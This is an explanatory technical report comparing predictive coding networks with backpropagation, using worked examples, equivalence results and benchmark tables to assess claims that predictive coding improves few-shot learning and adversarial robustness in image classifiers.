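# Predictive coding as a replacement for backpropagation, and its effect on adversarial robustness

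## Backpropagation, predictive coding and adversarial examples

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain's cortex processes sensory input. According to the theory, each level in a hierarchy of brain areas predicts the activity of the level below, and the signals that travel upwards carry mainly the errors in those predictions. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have turned the theory into a way of training artificial neural networks, as an alternative to backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all deep learning systems in use. Some advocates claim that, besides resembling the brain more closely, networks built on predictive coding can learn from fewer training examples and better resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them.

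### How backpropagation trains a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "ship". In a layered network, the pixels form the first layer and the scores form the last. Each unit after the first layer multiplies the activities of the units before it by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple, usually nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights using a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the right answer. A simple loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the scores and their correct values.

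Backpropagation is the standard method of computing how each weight affects the loss, by passing error derivatives backwards through the layers. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) describes the procedure. The network first makes a prediction from the input. The algorithm then computes an error term for every unit, indicating how that unit's activity should change to bring the output closer to the target. For an output unit, the error term is the target minus the prediction. For a unit in an earlier layer, it is the sum of the next layer's error terms, each weighted by the connection from the unit to that layer, with the sum multiplied by the slope of the unit's own nonlinear function. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the activity of the unit it comes from and the error term of the unit it leads to.

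Suppose a hidden unit connects to the "horse" output with weight 2 and to the "ship" output with weight −1. For a picture of a horse, the horse score is 0.3 too low and the ship score is 0.1 too high. The hidden unit's error term, leaving out the slope, is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.7. More activity in this unit would have lowered the loss, so training increases the weights leading into it from active units. Repeating the same sum layer by layer towards the input gives the correction for every weight in the network.

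### Objections to backpropagation as a model of the brain

A computer can do this because it holds every weight and activity in memory, but a synapse, the junction between two neurons, can't access all of those values. The value 0.7 depends on two output errors and two weights, and none of the four is present at the connections that have to change. In a deep network, such a value depends on every layer downstream. Whittington and Bogacz treat this lack of a local error signal as the major historical criticism of backpropagation as a model of learning in the brain. A local learning rule would solve this problem by changing each weight using only quantities available at the two units it connects.

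The example also used the weights 2 and −1 twice, to carry activity forwards and errors back. A brain that did the same would need a backward connection of matching strength for each forward one. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) traces this objection, known as the weight transport problem, to Stephen Grossberg in 1987 and Francis Crick in 1989. Neurons in the cortex do connect in both directions more often than expected by chance, but not always, and the two strengths would still need some way to align. The objection is somewhat weaker since *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that errors sent back through random weights can still train several layers.

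In backpropagation, the forward pass transmits information and the backward pass produces gradients. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) lists this use of two different computations among backpropagation's faults as a model of biological learning. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* points out that the backward signals adjust weights but do not directly alter the units' current activity. Each layer must also wait for the layers after it to finish before it can adjust, and the system has to store all the forward activities in the meantime. The waiting and storage are also a problem for engineers, because they make it harder to spread training over many small processors.

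Whether the brain uses backpropagation is disputed. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* argues that a form of the algorithm remains a viable account of learning in the cortex. It cites neurons that appear to encode errors, with mismatch responses in humans, other primates, mice and birds. This dispute is about biology and doesn't settle the question of robustness, since a network trained with a local rule can still be easy to fool.

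### From a model of visual cortex to a training method

*A Survey on Brain-Inspired Deep Learning via Predictive Coding* (Salvatori, Mali and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea behind predictive coding to compression methods of the 1950s, which save capacity by transmitting only what the receiver could not have predicted. The idea was later used in neuroscience to model the retina.

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied predictive coding to the visual cortex. In their model, feedback connections carry predictions from a higher area to a lower one, and feedforward connections return the residual, the part of the lower area's activity that the prediction missed. They trained a three-level network on patches of natural images, and units at its first level came to respond to oriented edges and bars, much as neurons in early visual cortex do.

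The model also explained why many cortical neurons respond strongly to a short line but weakly, or not at all, when the line extends beyond the small region that drives them. Rao and Ballard interpreted the response as a prediction error. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so the higher level predicts them well and little error remains. Of the 32 error units they examined in the model, 28 showed this effect. When they disabled the feedback, only 5 of those 28 still did.

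That network was trained without labels and did not classify anything. Karl Friston later formulated the scheme as approximate inference in a probabilistic model. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) adapted it to supervised training, where each input comes with a correct answer, or target. They fixed one end of the network to the input and the other to the target. The activities in between settle to reduce the prediction errors, and each weight then changes according to the activity at its two ends. For certain parameters, these weight changes converge to those of backpropagation. A predictive coding network (PCN) is a network whose layers predict one another's activity and which learns by reducing the prediction errors.

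In Rao and Ballard's model, the image sits at the bottom and the higher levels predict it. Whittington and Bogacz reversed this arrangement for supervised learning, putting the input at the top and having the network predict the label. Both arrangements are still used, and they can behave quite differently when someone tampers with the image.

Standard predictive coding answers the biological objection about local errors much better than the one about matching weights. In *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025), a weight change needs only information available at the synapse, but a change in a unit's activity needs a weighted sum of errors from a neighbouring layer. In Stenlund's equations, those errors arrive through the same weights that carry the predictions, used in reverse.

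### Adversarial examples and few-shot learning

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for one that increased the network's error. A second network trained on different data could also misclassify the same altered image, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

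Any statement about such attacks needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255 per pixel value. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, and each value lies between 0 and 255. The attacker may change every value by up to 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the picture shows a horse, the attack succeeds when the classifier labels the altered picture as anything other than "horse".

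This measure, called the maximum norm or ℓ∞, counts only the largest single change. Other budgets limit the overall size of the change instead. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences that keeps separate CIFAR-10 lists for the two kinds of budget. A defence's result under one norm is weak evidence of how well it would do under the other.

Changes this small can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. For the horse picture, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight (8/255 × 3,072). Random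 noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. A network that handles noisy images well may therefore still be easy to attack.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. Judging a classifier requires both. A program that labeled every CIFAR-10 image "horse" would give the same answer under any attack, but its clean and robust accuracy would both be only 10%.

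The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples from a simple one-step attack before adversarial training and 17.9% after it.

Later work trained against stronger attacks, which takes much more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the common ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary classifiers reach nearly 100% on the clean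 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' model first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, so rival approaches should be compared with it.

Few-shot learning means learning to recognise a class from a handful of labelled examples, perhaps one or five, where ordinary training might use thousands. It is a separate problem from adversarial robustness because it involves no attacker, and a method could do well at one and fail completely at the other.

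### Why people expected a brain-like method to help

Small perturbations rarely fool people, and people can learn a new category from a few examples. If the brain does not learn by backpropagation, a learning method closer to the brain's might have the same strengths. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes the related suggestion that defences might borrow from whatever biological mechanisms protect human vision.

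This is a reason to run experiments, but it is weak evidence, partly because the human advantage is smaller than it first appears. The same 2019 review cites work in which images that fool networks also fooled people who had little time to look. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. They attribute the remaining errors to images that the attack changed so much that the original label no longer fit, and they show an image originally labeled as a horse as an example. The 74% and 90% figures are also not directly comparable, because the attack exploited the gradients of a particular network, and nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system in the same way.

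The larger difficulty is that human vision differs from a CIFAR-10 classifier in many ways, including its wiring, its feedback connections and a lifetime of varied experience. The learning rule is only one possible reason people are harder to fool. Likeness to the brain on one measure does not guarantee robustness either. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) examined networks that predict recorded brain responses to images, and found that several designs did so about equally well. Tiny targeted changes to the images still easily changed those predictions. The study compared finished networks rather than learning rules, so it does not count against predictive coding in particular.

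### Three uses of the name

Researchers who report that "predictive coding" improves robustness may mean any of three different things.

The predictive coding network (PCN) of Whittington and Bogacz uses predictive coding as a rule for training weights. After training, with the input fixed and the output free, the network's activities settle to the values that a single ordinary forward pass would give. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) relies on this equivalence to switch one network between predictive coding and backpropagation. A PCN classifier run this way has no special defence against an attacked image, so any extra robustness must come from its trained weights. Where the rule closely reproduces backpropagation's weight changes, there is little reason to expect different weights or a different response to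 attack.

Researchers can also add predictive coding to a classifier already trained with backpropagation. In a predictive feedback network, later layers predict the activity of earlier ones at test time, and the activities change over several steps to reduce the prediction error before the network produces its output. This changes the computation on an attacked image, but the classifier's weights were not learned with a local learning rule.

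The remaining use is to clean the classifier's input without changing the classifier. A generative network, which has learned to produce images like those in its training set, reconstructs the image and passes the reconstruction to the classifier. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) describes PCNs that remove random noise from small greyscale images of digits and clothing without being trained for that task. Those demonstrations involved no attacker, and random noise is easier to handle than an adversarial perturbation, for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave. Still, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) credits the strongest widely adopted results to adversarial training and to cleaning inputs as a defence, which is usually called purification. The "predictive learning" that the 2026 paper proposes is a form of pretraining without labels,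 and is not one of the three uses discussed here.

A result for one use of predictive coding does not carry over to the others. If added feedback makes a classifier harder to attack, that is no evidence for replacing backpropagation, which trained the classifier. Nor would finding that a PCN's weights are robust show that feedback at test time helps. Salvatori and colleagues call predictive coding networks "naturally more robust" than standard models trained with backpropagation, and credit the settling process, which spreads error signals across the whole network. In a supervised classifier, this spreading happens during training, so their claim concerns the training rule. They do not specify there what the networks are robust against, and in the next sentences they discuss stable training and less searching for good settings, not resistance to attacks.

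## How predictive coding trains a network

A PCN for classification can have the same layers and weights as an ordinary feedforward network, which computes each layer's activity directly from the layer before it. In a PCN, the hidden activities are instead variables that can take any value, and training penalises any gap between an activity and the value that the previous layer predicts for it.

### The energy and the two updates

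Write x_0 for the input, x_L for the output, and x_1 to x_{L−1} for the hidden layers. W_l stands for the weights leading into layer l, and f for the units' nonlinear function. Layer l−1 predicts an activity of f(W_l x_{l−1}) for layer l, and the prediction error is

e_l = x_l − f(W_l x_{l−1}).

The energy is half the sum of the squared errors over all units and layers:

F = ½ Σ ‖x_l − f(W_l x_{l−1})‖², with l running from 1 to L.

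*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) derives this formula from a probabilistic model in which each layer's activity follows a bell curve of fixed width centred on its predicted value. Lowering F then means finding more probable activities. For training, though, F can be treated simply as a quantity to minimise.

Training on one labelled example has four steps:

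1. Set x_0 to the input and run an ordinary forward pass, which gives the hidden layers their starting values.
2. Set x_L to the target, and hold both ends of the network at these values. Researchers call this clamping.
3. Keep the weights fixed and change the hidden activities, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers F. This is the inference phase, and it normally runs until the activities stop changing.
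4. Keep the activities fixed and change every weight once, again in the direction that lowers F.

Just after step 2, every error is zero except the one at the output, so F equals the ordinary squared-error loss. The inference phase then spreads this error over the whole network.

The rule for step 3 comes from differentiating F. A hidden activity x_l appears in two of the terms: in its own error, and in the prediction it makes for the next layer. The derivative therefore has two parts, and a step against it is

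Δx_l = γ [ −e_l + W_{l+1}ᵀ ( f′(W_{l+1} x_l) ⊙ e_{l+1} ) ].

Here γ is the step size, f′ is the slope of f, ⊙ multiplies two lists unit by unit, and ᵀ means using the weights in the reverse direction. The first part pulls the activity back towards what the layer below predicts. The second part, which still has the weight transport problem, moves the activity towards a value that would predict the next layer better.

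The weights W_l appear in only one term, so their update is simpler:

ΔW_l = η ( f′(W_l x_{l−1}) ⊙ e_l ) x_{l−1}ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from and the error of the unit it leads to, scaled by that unit's slope. Nothing from further away enters the formula, which is why predictive coding counts as a local learning rule. Some papers apply f before the weights instead of after them. The slope then drops out of the weight update and appears only in the activity update, as f′(x_l).

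The inference phase slows training. Van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek (2024), in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning*, estimate that a weight update with T settling steps takes about T times as long as one in backpropagation when run on a single processor. All layers can settle at the same time, so parallel hardware could recover some of that time. An incremental version changes the weights after every settling step, without waiting for the activities to converge.

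### A network with one hidden unit

The smallest useful example is a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1, both weights are 1, and the target is 2. The forward pass gives 1 at both the hidden unit and the output, so the output is too low by 1.

Call the hidden activity z. With both ends clamped, the energy is

F = ½(z − 1)² + ½(2 − z)².

At the starting value z = 1, the first error is 0, the second is 1, and F is 0.5. With a step size of 0.25, z moves to 1.25, then 1.375, then about 1.44, halving the remaining distance each time. It settles at 1.5, where both errors are 0.5 and F is 0.25.

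*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song et al., 2024) compares this process to a machine made of rods and springs, in which F is the energy stored in the springs. In the example, one spring pulls the hidden unit towards 1 and an equally strong spring pulls it towards 2, so the unit comes to rest at 1.5.

Once the values settle, each weight changes by the learning rate η times its error times its input. The first weight changes by η × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5η, and the second by η × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75η. Backpropagation instead uses the values from the forward pass. The output error is 1, the hidden unit's activity is 1, and the error passed back through the second weight is also 1, so both weights change by η.

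| | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity used in the update | 1.5 | 1 |
| Error at the hidden unit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error at the output | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change in first weight | 0.5η | η |
| Change in second weight | 0.75η | η |

Predictive coding changes the second weight one and a half times as much as the first, while backpropagation changes both equally. The two updates point about 11 degrees apart, so a smaller learning rate for backpropagation would not remove the difference.

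The extra change in the second weight has a simple explanation. For any input x, target y and weights w_1 and w_2, Innocenti solves this network exactly. The hidden unit settles at (w_1x + w_2y)/(1 + w_2²), and the energy there is

F* = loss / (1 + w_2²).

A PCN that settles fully before each weight change is therefore doing gradient descent on F*, a rescaled version of the loss. Training can lower F* by bringing the output closer to the target, which accounts for 0.5η of the change in each weight, or by increasing w_2 to enlarge the denominator, which accounts for the remaining 0.25η. The second effect fades as the loss approaches zero.

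Innocenti extends the formula to linear networks of any depth, where the single number 1 + w_2² becomes a matrix built from the weights of all layers after the first. The calculated energies matched simulations closely for networks with 2, 5 and 10 hidden layers. Nonlinear networks have no such exact formula, but some of the linear theory's predictions also held for them in Innocenti's experiments.

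### When the updates match backpropagation's

Once the activities have settled, the two parts of the activity update cancel, which leaves

e_l = W_{l+1}ᵀ ( f′(W_{l+1} x_l) ⊙ e_{l+1} ).

Backpropagation uses the same recursion to pass its error terms backwards, so a settled PCN's errors are in the proportions backpropagation would give for the network's current activities. The weight updates still differ from backpropagation's because settling changes the errors and activities used to compute them. In the example, the output error fell from 1 to 0.5, and the hidden activity rose from 1 to 1.5. Researchers have found several ways to make these changes vanish or to keep them out of the weight update.

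Whittington and Bogacz gave the first such result in 2017, for fully connected networks. Innocenti describes its condition as giving the input more influence than the output. In the spring picture, this stiffens the springs near the input so that the hidden activities barely move from their forward-pass values. If the first squared error in the example counts 99 times as much as the second, the hidden unit settles at 1.01 instead of 1.5. Its error is 0.01, but the factor of 99 also multiplies the first weight's update, making it 0.99η. The second weight's update is almost exactly η. Both are close to backpropagation's updates, and a larger factor would bring them closer.

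A later result by Millidge and colleagues, which Innocenti also summarises, covers arbitrary computation graphs. These are networks built from any differentiable operations, including convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, and recurrent networks, which feed activity back into themselves. The result depends on the "fixed prediction assumption", under which every prediction keeps its forward-pass value while the errors settle, even though the activities behind the predictions change. In the example, the output error stays at 1, the hidden unit moves until its own error is also 1, and the weight updates use the original hidden activity of 1. Both weights then change by η, as in backpropagation.

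Song and colleagues obtained exact equivalence with backpropagation in 2020 by timing the weight changes. *Predictive Coding Inspires Effective Alternatives to Backpropagation* (Song, 2021) develops this variant further. The network starts from a forward pass, so the only error is at the output. With a step size of 1, this error moves back one layer per step, and each layer's weights change when the error first reaches it. In the example, the second weight changes immediately, by η. In the same step, the hidden unit moves from 1 to 2, using the old value of the second weight. Its error is now 1, and the first weight changes by η. The match is exact because each layer's weights change before further settling can alter its error.

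These results show that a network can compute backpropagation's updates with predictive coding machinery, but they are weaker evidence that unmodified predictive coding does so. In *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, Rosenbaum (2021) points out that the usual probabilistic derivations of predictive coding do not produce the fixed prediction assumption. Researchers add it separately, and the equivalence relies on it. Rosenbaum also argues that any neural circuit able to hold its predictions fixed in this way could carry out backpropagation directly, in which case the modified version has no clear advantage in biological plausibility. Rosenbaum notes that backpropagation itself becomes local once feedback connections carry the gradients upstream, though this requires matching forward and backward weights.

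Two more recent results need neither frozen predictions nor precise timing. *PotentialEP* (2026) replaces the clamped target with a weak, constant pull on the network's final unit. The strength of the pull sets the last error, so settling can't shrink it, and the recursion carries the error back through the layers. If the pull is weak enough, the hidden activities hardly change, and the settled errors, divided by the pull's strength, are close to the values a backward pass would compute. The discrepancy is proportional to that strength.

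*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) studies how network size affects the difference between the weight gradients of predictive coding and backpropagation. It considers linear networks whose weights shrink at a suitable rate as layers get wider. At a fixed depth, the difference falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of units per layer. For linear networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the difference also disappears when depth and width grow together, as long as the ratio of depth to width approaches zero.

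Innocenti's formula for the small network suggests why. With N hidden units instead of one, the denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. If each weight is about 1/N, their squares add up to about 1/N. For a thousand hidden units, F* is then the loss divided by roughly 1.001, so training a PCN minimises almost the same function as training an ordinary network. This result is more of a problem for claims about robustness than the earlier results, because it applies to predictive coding without special modifications. However, it depends on how the weights scale, and the proof covers only linear networks.

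If predictive coding makes exactly the same weight updates as backpropagation, the learning rule can't improve robustness, because two networks that start with the same weights and make the same updates end up identical. If the updates are only approximately the same, small differences can grow over many updates, but approximate equivalence gives no reason to expect them to favour robustness. Any robustness advantage of predictive coding therefore has to come from conditions in which the two methods differ.

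### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating these differences as approximation errors, because standard predictive coding follows a different principle, which they call prospective configuration. The network first settles into activities that fit the target, and then the weights change to make those activities more likely next time. In backpropagation, the weights change first, and new activities follow when the network next sees the input.

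In the one-unit example, settling moves the hidden unit toward the value it will have after learning. The forward pass originally gives the unit a value of 1, and settling raises it to 1.5. Repeating the predictive coding updates in very small steps until the output reaches 2 raises both the first weight and the hidden activity to about 1.38. The settled value is somewhat higher than this, but much closer to it than 1 is.

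The benefit is easier to see when one hidden unit feeds two outputs. Song and colleagues describe a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but does not hear the water. Learning should lower its expectation of the sound without changing its expectation of the smell.

In a small example network, an input of 1 feeds a hidden unit, which feeds one output for sound and one for the smell of salmon. All three weights equal 1, so both outputs start at 1. The targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation finds an error of −1 at the sound output and none at the smell output. It lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from there to the sound output by η each, and leaves the weight to the smell output unchanged. The sound output falls by about 2η, as intended, but the smell output also depends on the hidden unit,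 so it falls by η even though it was already correct. This unwanted change is about half the size of the correction.

In a PCN, the hidden unit first settles at ⅔, a compromise between its original value of 1, the smell's pull towards 1 and the sound's pull towards 0. It then predicts too little smell, which creates a positive error of ⅓ at the smell output, where there was no error before. This error increases the weight to the smell, which offsets most of the damage. After a small update, the sound output has fallen by 7η/9 and the smell output by only η/9, so each unit of correction causes one-seventh of a unit of damage.

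Song and colleagues measure this effect with "target alignment", the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the direct route to the target. A value of 1 means the outputs move straight towards the target. For the small update above, target alignment is about 0.99 with predictive coding and 0.89 with backpropagation. In their simulations of larger, randomly generated networks, alignment under backpropagation fell as the networks got deeper and stayed much higher under predictive coding. They also report faster learning in several settings, including tasks with few training examples.

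According to Innocenti, the settled activities equal, to a second-order approximation, the forward-pass activities minus a correction, which is the loss gradient divided by a measure of curvature. In the one-unit network, the loss gradient at the hidden unit is −1 and the curvature is 2, so the activity should move from 1 to 1.5. The approximation is exact here because the energy of a linear network is quadratic in its activities. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, a PCN therefore takes some account of curvature, even though each individual update uses only first-order information.

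Innocenti notes that in linear networks, the settled activities are an average of the forward-pass values and the local targets from target propagation, an older algorithm that gives each layer a desired activity to aim for. In the example, the hidden unit has a forward-pass value of 1 and would need a value of 2 to produce the right output, so it settles between them. If the error at the output counts for much more than the error near the input, the hidden unit moves almost all the way to 2, and predictive coding approaches target propagation. Whittington and Bogacz used the opposite weighting, in which the error near the input counts for much more. Standard predictive coding is somewhere in between, and how far it departs from backpropagation depends on the weights, the width and the size of the error.

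Prospective configuration reduces the side effects that learning one output has on other outputs for the same input, whereas adversarial robustness depends on how much an output changes when the input changes slightly. A learning rule could therefore reduce these side effects without improving robustness. The energy contains no term that penalises sensitivity to the input, and clamping holds the image fixed throughout the inference phase of training.

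### What a trained PCN does with an attacked image

After training, a PCN is usually used to classify an image by clamping the input and leaving the output free. Running the inference phase would then settle to the same activities as an ordinary forward pass. With no target fixing the output, it changes until its error is zero. By the recursion for settled errors, the error in the last hidden layer is a weighted sum of the output errors, so it is zero too, and the same argument applies to every earlier layer. F is therefore zero, and each activity equals its prediction, x_l = f(W_l x_{l−1}).

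Van Zwol and colleagues therefore describe such a network as equivalent to a feedforward network during testing. The forward pass is the one state where settling can end, because the argument assumed only that the activities have stopped changing.

The argument holds for any input, including one that an attacker has altered. Given an adversarial image, a PCN settles to the forward pass for that image, so settling does not pull the hidden activities back towards those of the clean image. The energy is zero in this case too, so it cannot reveal the attack. The feedback that distinguishes a PCN from an ordinary network works only during training, when a target is present.

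Any extra robustness must lie in the weights, so researchers can test for it by copying the weights into a standard feedforward network and attacking that network with the same gradient-based tools used on any other classifier. If the architecture, data and starting weights are held equal, any difference in robust accuracy comes from the training procedure.

The one-unit network cannot show such a difference. It fits its training example whenever the product of its two weights is 2, so the solutions form a curve, and the two methods arrive at different points on it. With very small steps from starting weights of 1 and 1, backpropagation reaches about 1.41 and 1.41, and predictive coding reaches about 1.38 and 1.45. But the output is always the product of the weights times the input, so if an attacker changes the input by ε, the output changes by 2ε at every point on the curve.

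Innocenti does prove that this network's solutions are flatter for a PCN, meaning that F* rises less steeply than the loss when the weights move away from a solution. In simulations, a small PCN was also less affected by random noise added to its weights after training. This robustness could be useful in a brain or in imprecise hardware, where connection strengths fluctuate. However, an adversarial attack changes the image, not the weights, and the sensitivity to the input is the same everywhere on the curve of solutions, whatever the curvature.

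When the training data don't determine a network's weights, different learning methods could reach solutions that differ in robustness. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of two pixels, and its only training example has both pixels equal to 1 and a target of 2. Weights of 1 and 1 give zero training loss, and so do weights of 3 and −1. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the output can shift by up to 2ε with the first pair of weights and 4ε with the second. Which solution the network reaches depends on its initial weights and how it learns.

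An image classifier has thousands of inputs and usually far more weights than it needs to fit its training set, so predictive coding and backpropagation could well reach solutions with different sensitivities. The update rules don't guarantee that predictive coding's solution will be less sensitive. Both rules change the first layer's weights by an error multiplied by the input, so plain gradient steps can only add multiples of the training images to those weights. In the two-pixel case, starting weights of 2 and −2 lead to 3 and −1, because every step adds the same amount to both. Even in a network with hidden layers, neither rule removes the first layer's sensitivity to patterns that are orthogonal to all the training images. Later layers can amplify or suppress the first layer's output, and this is one place where the two rules could differ.

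### Networks that still settle at test time

The forward-pass argument depends on the direction of the predictions. It applies to PCNs that predict from the input towards the label, which van Zwol and colleagues call discriminative. A generative PCN predicts in the other direction, from the label towards the image, as in Rao and Ballard's original arrangement. The error for a layer then becomes the difference between its activity and the prediction coming from the layer above:

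e_l = x_l − f(W_{l+1} x_{l+1}).

Training works as before, with both ends clamped. Producing an image from a label now takes a single pass, but classification requires clamping the image and searching for the label and hidden activities that would best predict it. A few hundred hidden units normally cannot reproduce every pixel of an arbitrary image, so some errors remain above zero. The network settles into a compromise between the image and what it has learned about images, and a small change to the image can affect the label only by shifting that compromise.

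This could affect adversarial robustness at test time, but it lowers ordinary accuracy. Van Zwol and colleagues conclude that generative PCNs classify less well than discriminative ones, and that discriminative PCNs are poor generators. They also describe PC graphs, in which any unit may predict any other. A discriminative PCN is the special case in which all predictions run forwards, and most other arrangements need iterative settling to produce an answer. The recent PCN in *PotentialEP* also settles whenever it is used. It generates images, and its hidden activities must settle to provide the direction in which each image should change.

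*Bidirectional Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz) combines the two directions. Each hidden layer receives one prediction from the layer below and another from the layer above, through separate sets of weights, and the energy is a weighted sum of both kinds of squared error. The network starts with a fast forward pass and then settles. When it classifies, it reads the label after 100 settling steps. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, its accuracy was comparable to that of a discriminative PCN and a network trained with backpropagation. It also generated recognisable images of each class, which the discriminative PCN could not do.

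An earlier hybrid model used a forward network only to set the starting activities, which then settled in a generative PCN. The hybrid classified less accurately than the bidirectional network. The gap was more than 45% in one CIFAR-10 experiment, where the top layer had to represent both the label and other features of the image.

With only its forward predictions, a bidirectional PCN would settle to zero error, by the argument above. With the backward predictions included, the activities produced by the forward pass generally no longer have the lowest energy, because they may predict the image poorly, so settling can change the network's answer.

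Oliviers and colleagues illustrate the effect on the energy with XOR, a toy problem in which the task is to determine whether two binary inputs differ. A discriminative PCN assigned low energy to broad regions that included implausible inputs, as one would expect from a network that can reach zero energy for any input. A generative PCN had a single low point for each class, at the average of its members, and so missed the structure of the problem. The bidirectional network had separate low points at the valid combinations. With MNIST digits, the bidirectional network's low-energy images looked realistic, whereas those of a discriminative and a generative PCN trained separately and then combined were poorly formed.

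An energy that is low for realistic images and high for others could in principle help against attacks. The closest evidence from Oliviers and colleagues comes from experiments in which they hid up to 90% of each MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image and let the network fill in the missing pixels as it settled. The bidirectional network kept a high accuracy with 80% of the pixels missing, while the discriminative PCN and the network trained with backpropagation failed once more than half were missing. The generative PCN also coped to some extent, but was less accurate throughout. Larger bidirectional networks had a similar advantage on CIFAR-10 and on two datasets with more classes.

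Missing pixels are an easier problem than adversarial ones because the network is told which pixels are missing. In these experiments, it clamps the remaining pixels and leaves the missing ones free. An adversarial perturbation may alter every pixel slightly, and nothing marks the altered values as wrong. If the network clamps the whole attacked image, settling can change how the hidden layers represent the image but can't correct its pixels. Letting the pixels change too would make the method more like cleaning the input before classification, and would raise the question of how far they should change before the network erases genuine detail.

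Bidirectional networks learn their weights with a local rule and also use feedback at test time, so a gain in robustness could come from either. Separating the two effects would require comparing these networks with one that has the same bidirectional connections and settling process but is trained with backpropagation.

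## How well predictive coding matches backpropagation in benchmarks

A PCN can only replace a network trained with backpropagation if it does ordinary tasks about as well. Its accuracy on those tasks also matters for claims about robustness. If a study compares a poorly trained PCN with a well-trained backpropagation network, any difference in robustness could come from the poor training rather than the learning rule.

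### The PCX benchmark

For years, researchers tested PCNs on small tasks of their own choosing and rarely compared their results. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks Made Simple* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a shared software library, PCX, and a standard set of tests. The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two harder colour photograph datasets, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The smallest network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 128 units. The largest was ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections. The other three, VGG-5, VGG-7 and VGG-9, were plain convolutional networks with five, seven and nine layers.

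The team tuned backpropagation and predictive coding separately. For both, they searched over the learning rate, weight decay and activation function. For predictive coding, they also searched over the step size, momentum and number of steps in the inference phase. Each reported accuracy is the average of five training runs with different random seeds.

The team allowed only 4 to 8 settling steps for the smallest networks and at most 24 for ResNet-18, to keep training times similar to backpropagation's. More steps can improve accuracy. The benchmark therefore often tests predictive coding well before the network reaches the fully settled state that most of the theory assumes.

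On the two greyscale datasets, standard predictive coding and backpropagation were almost equally accurate. Both reached 98.3% on MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST predictive coding reached 89.6% and backpropagation 89.5%. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly in the colour photograph datasets. For standard predictive coding and backpropagation, each figure is the better of two loss functions, and "best PC" is the highest figure for any of the six predictive coding methods in the benchmark.

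| Network | CIFAR-10: standard PC | CIFAR-10: best PC | CIFAR-10: backpropagation | Tiny ImageNet: standard PC | Tiny ImageNet: best PC | Tiny ImageNet: backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.3 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
| VGG-7 | 84.6 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| VGG-9 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 70.4 | 93.2 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 58.0 |

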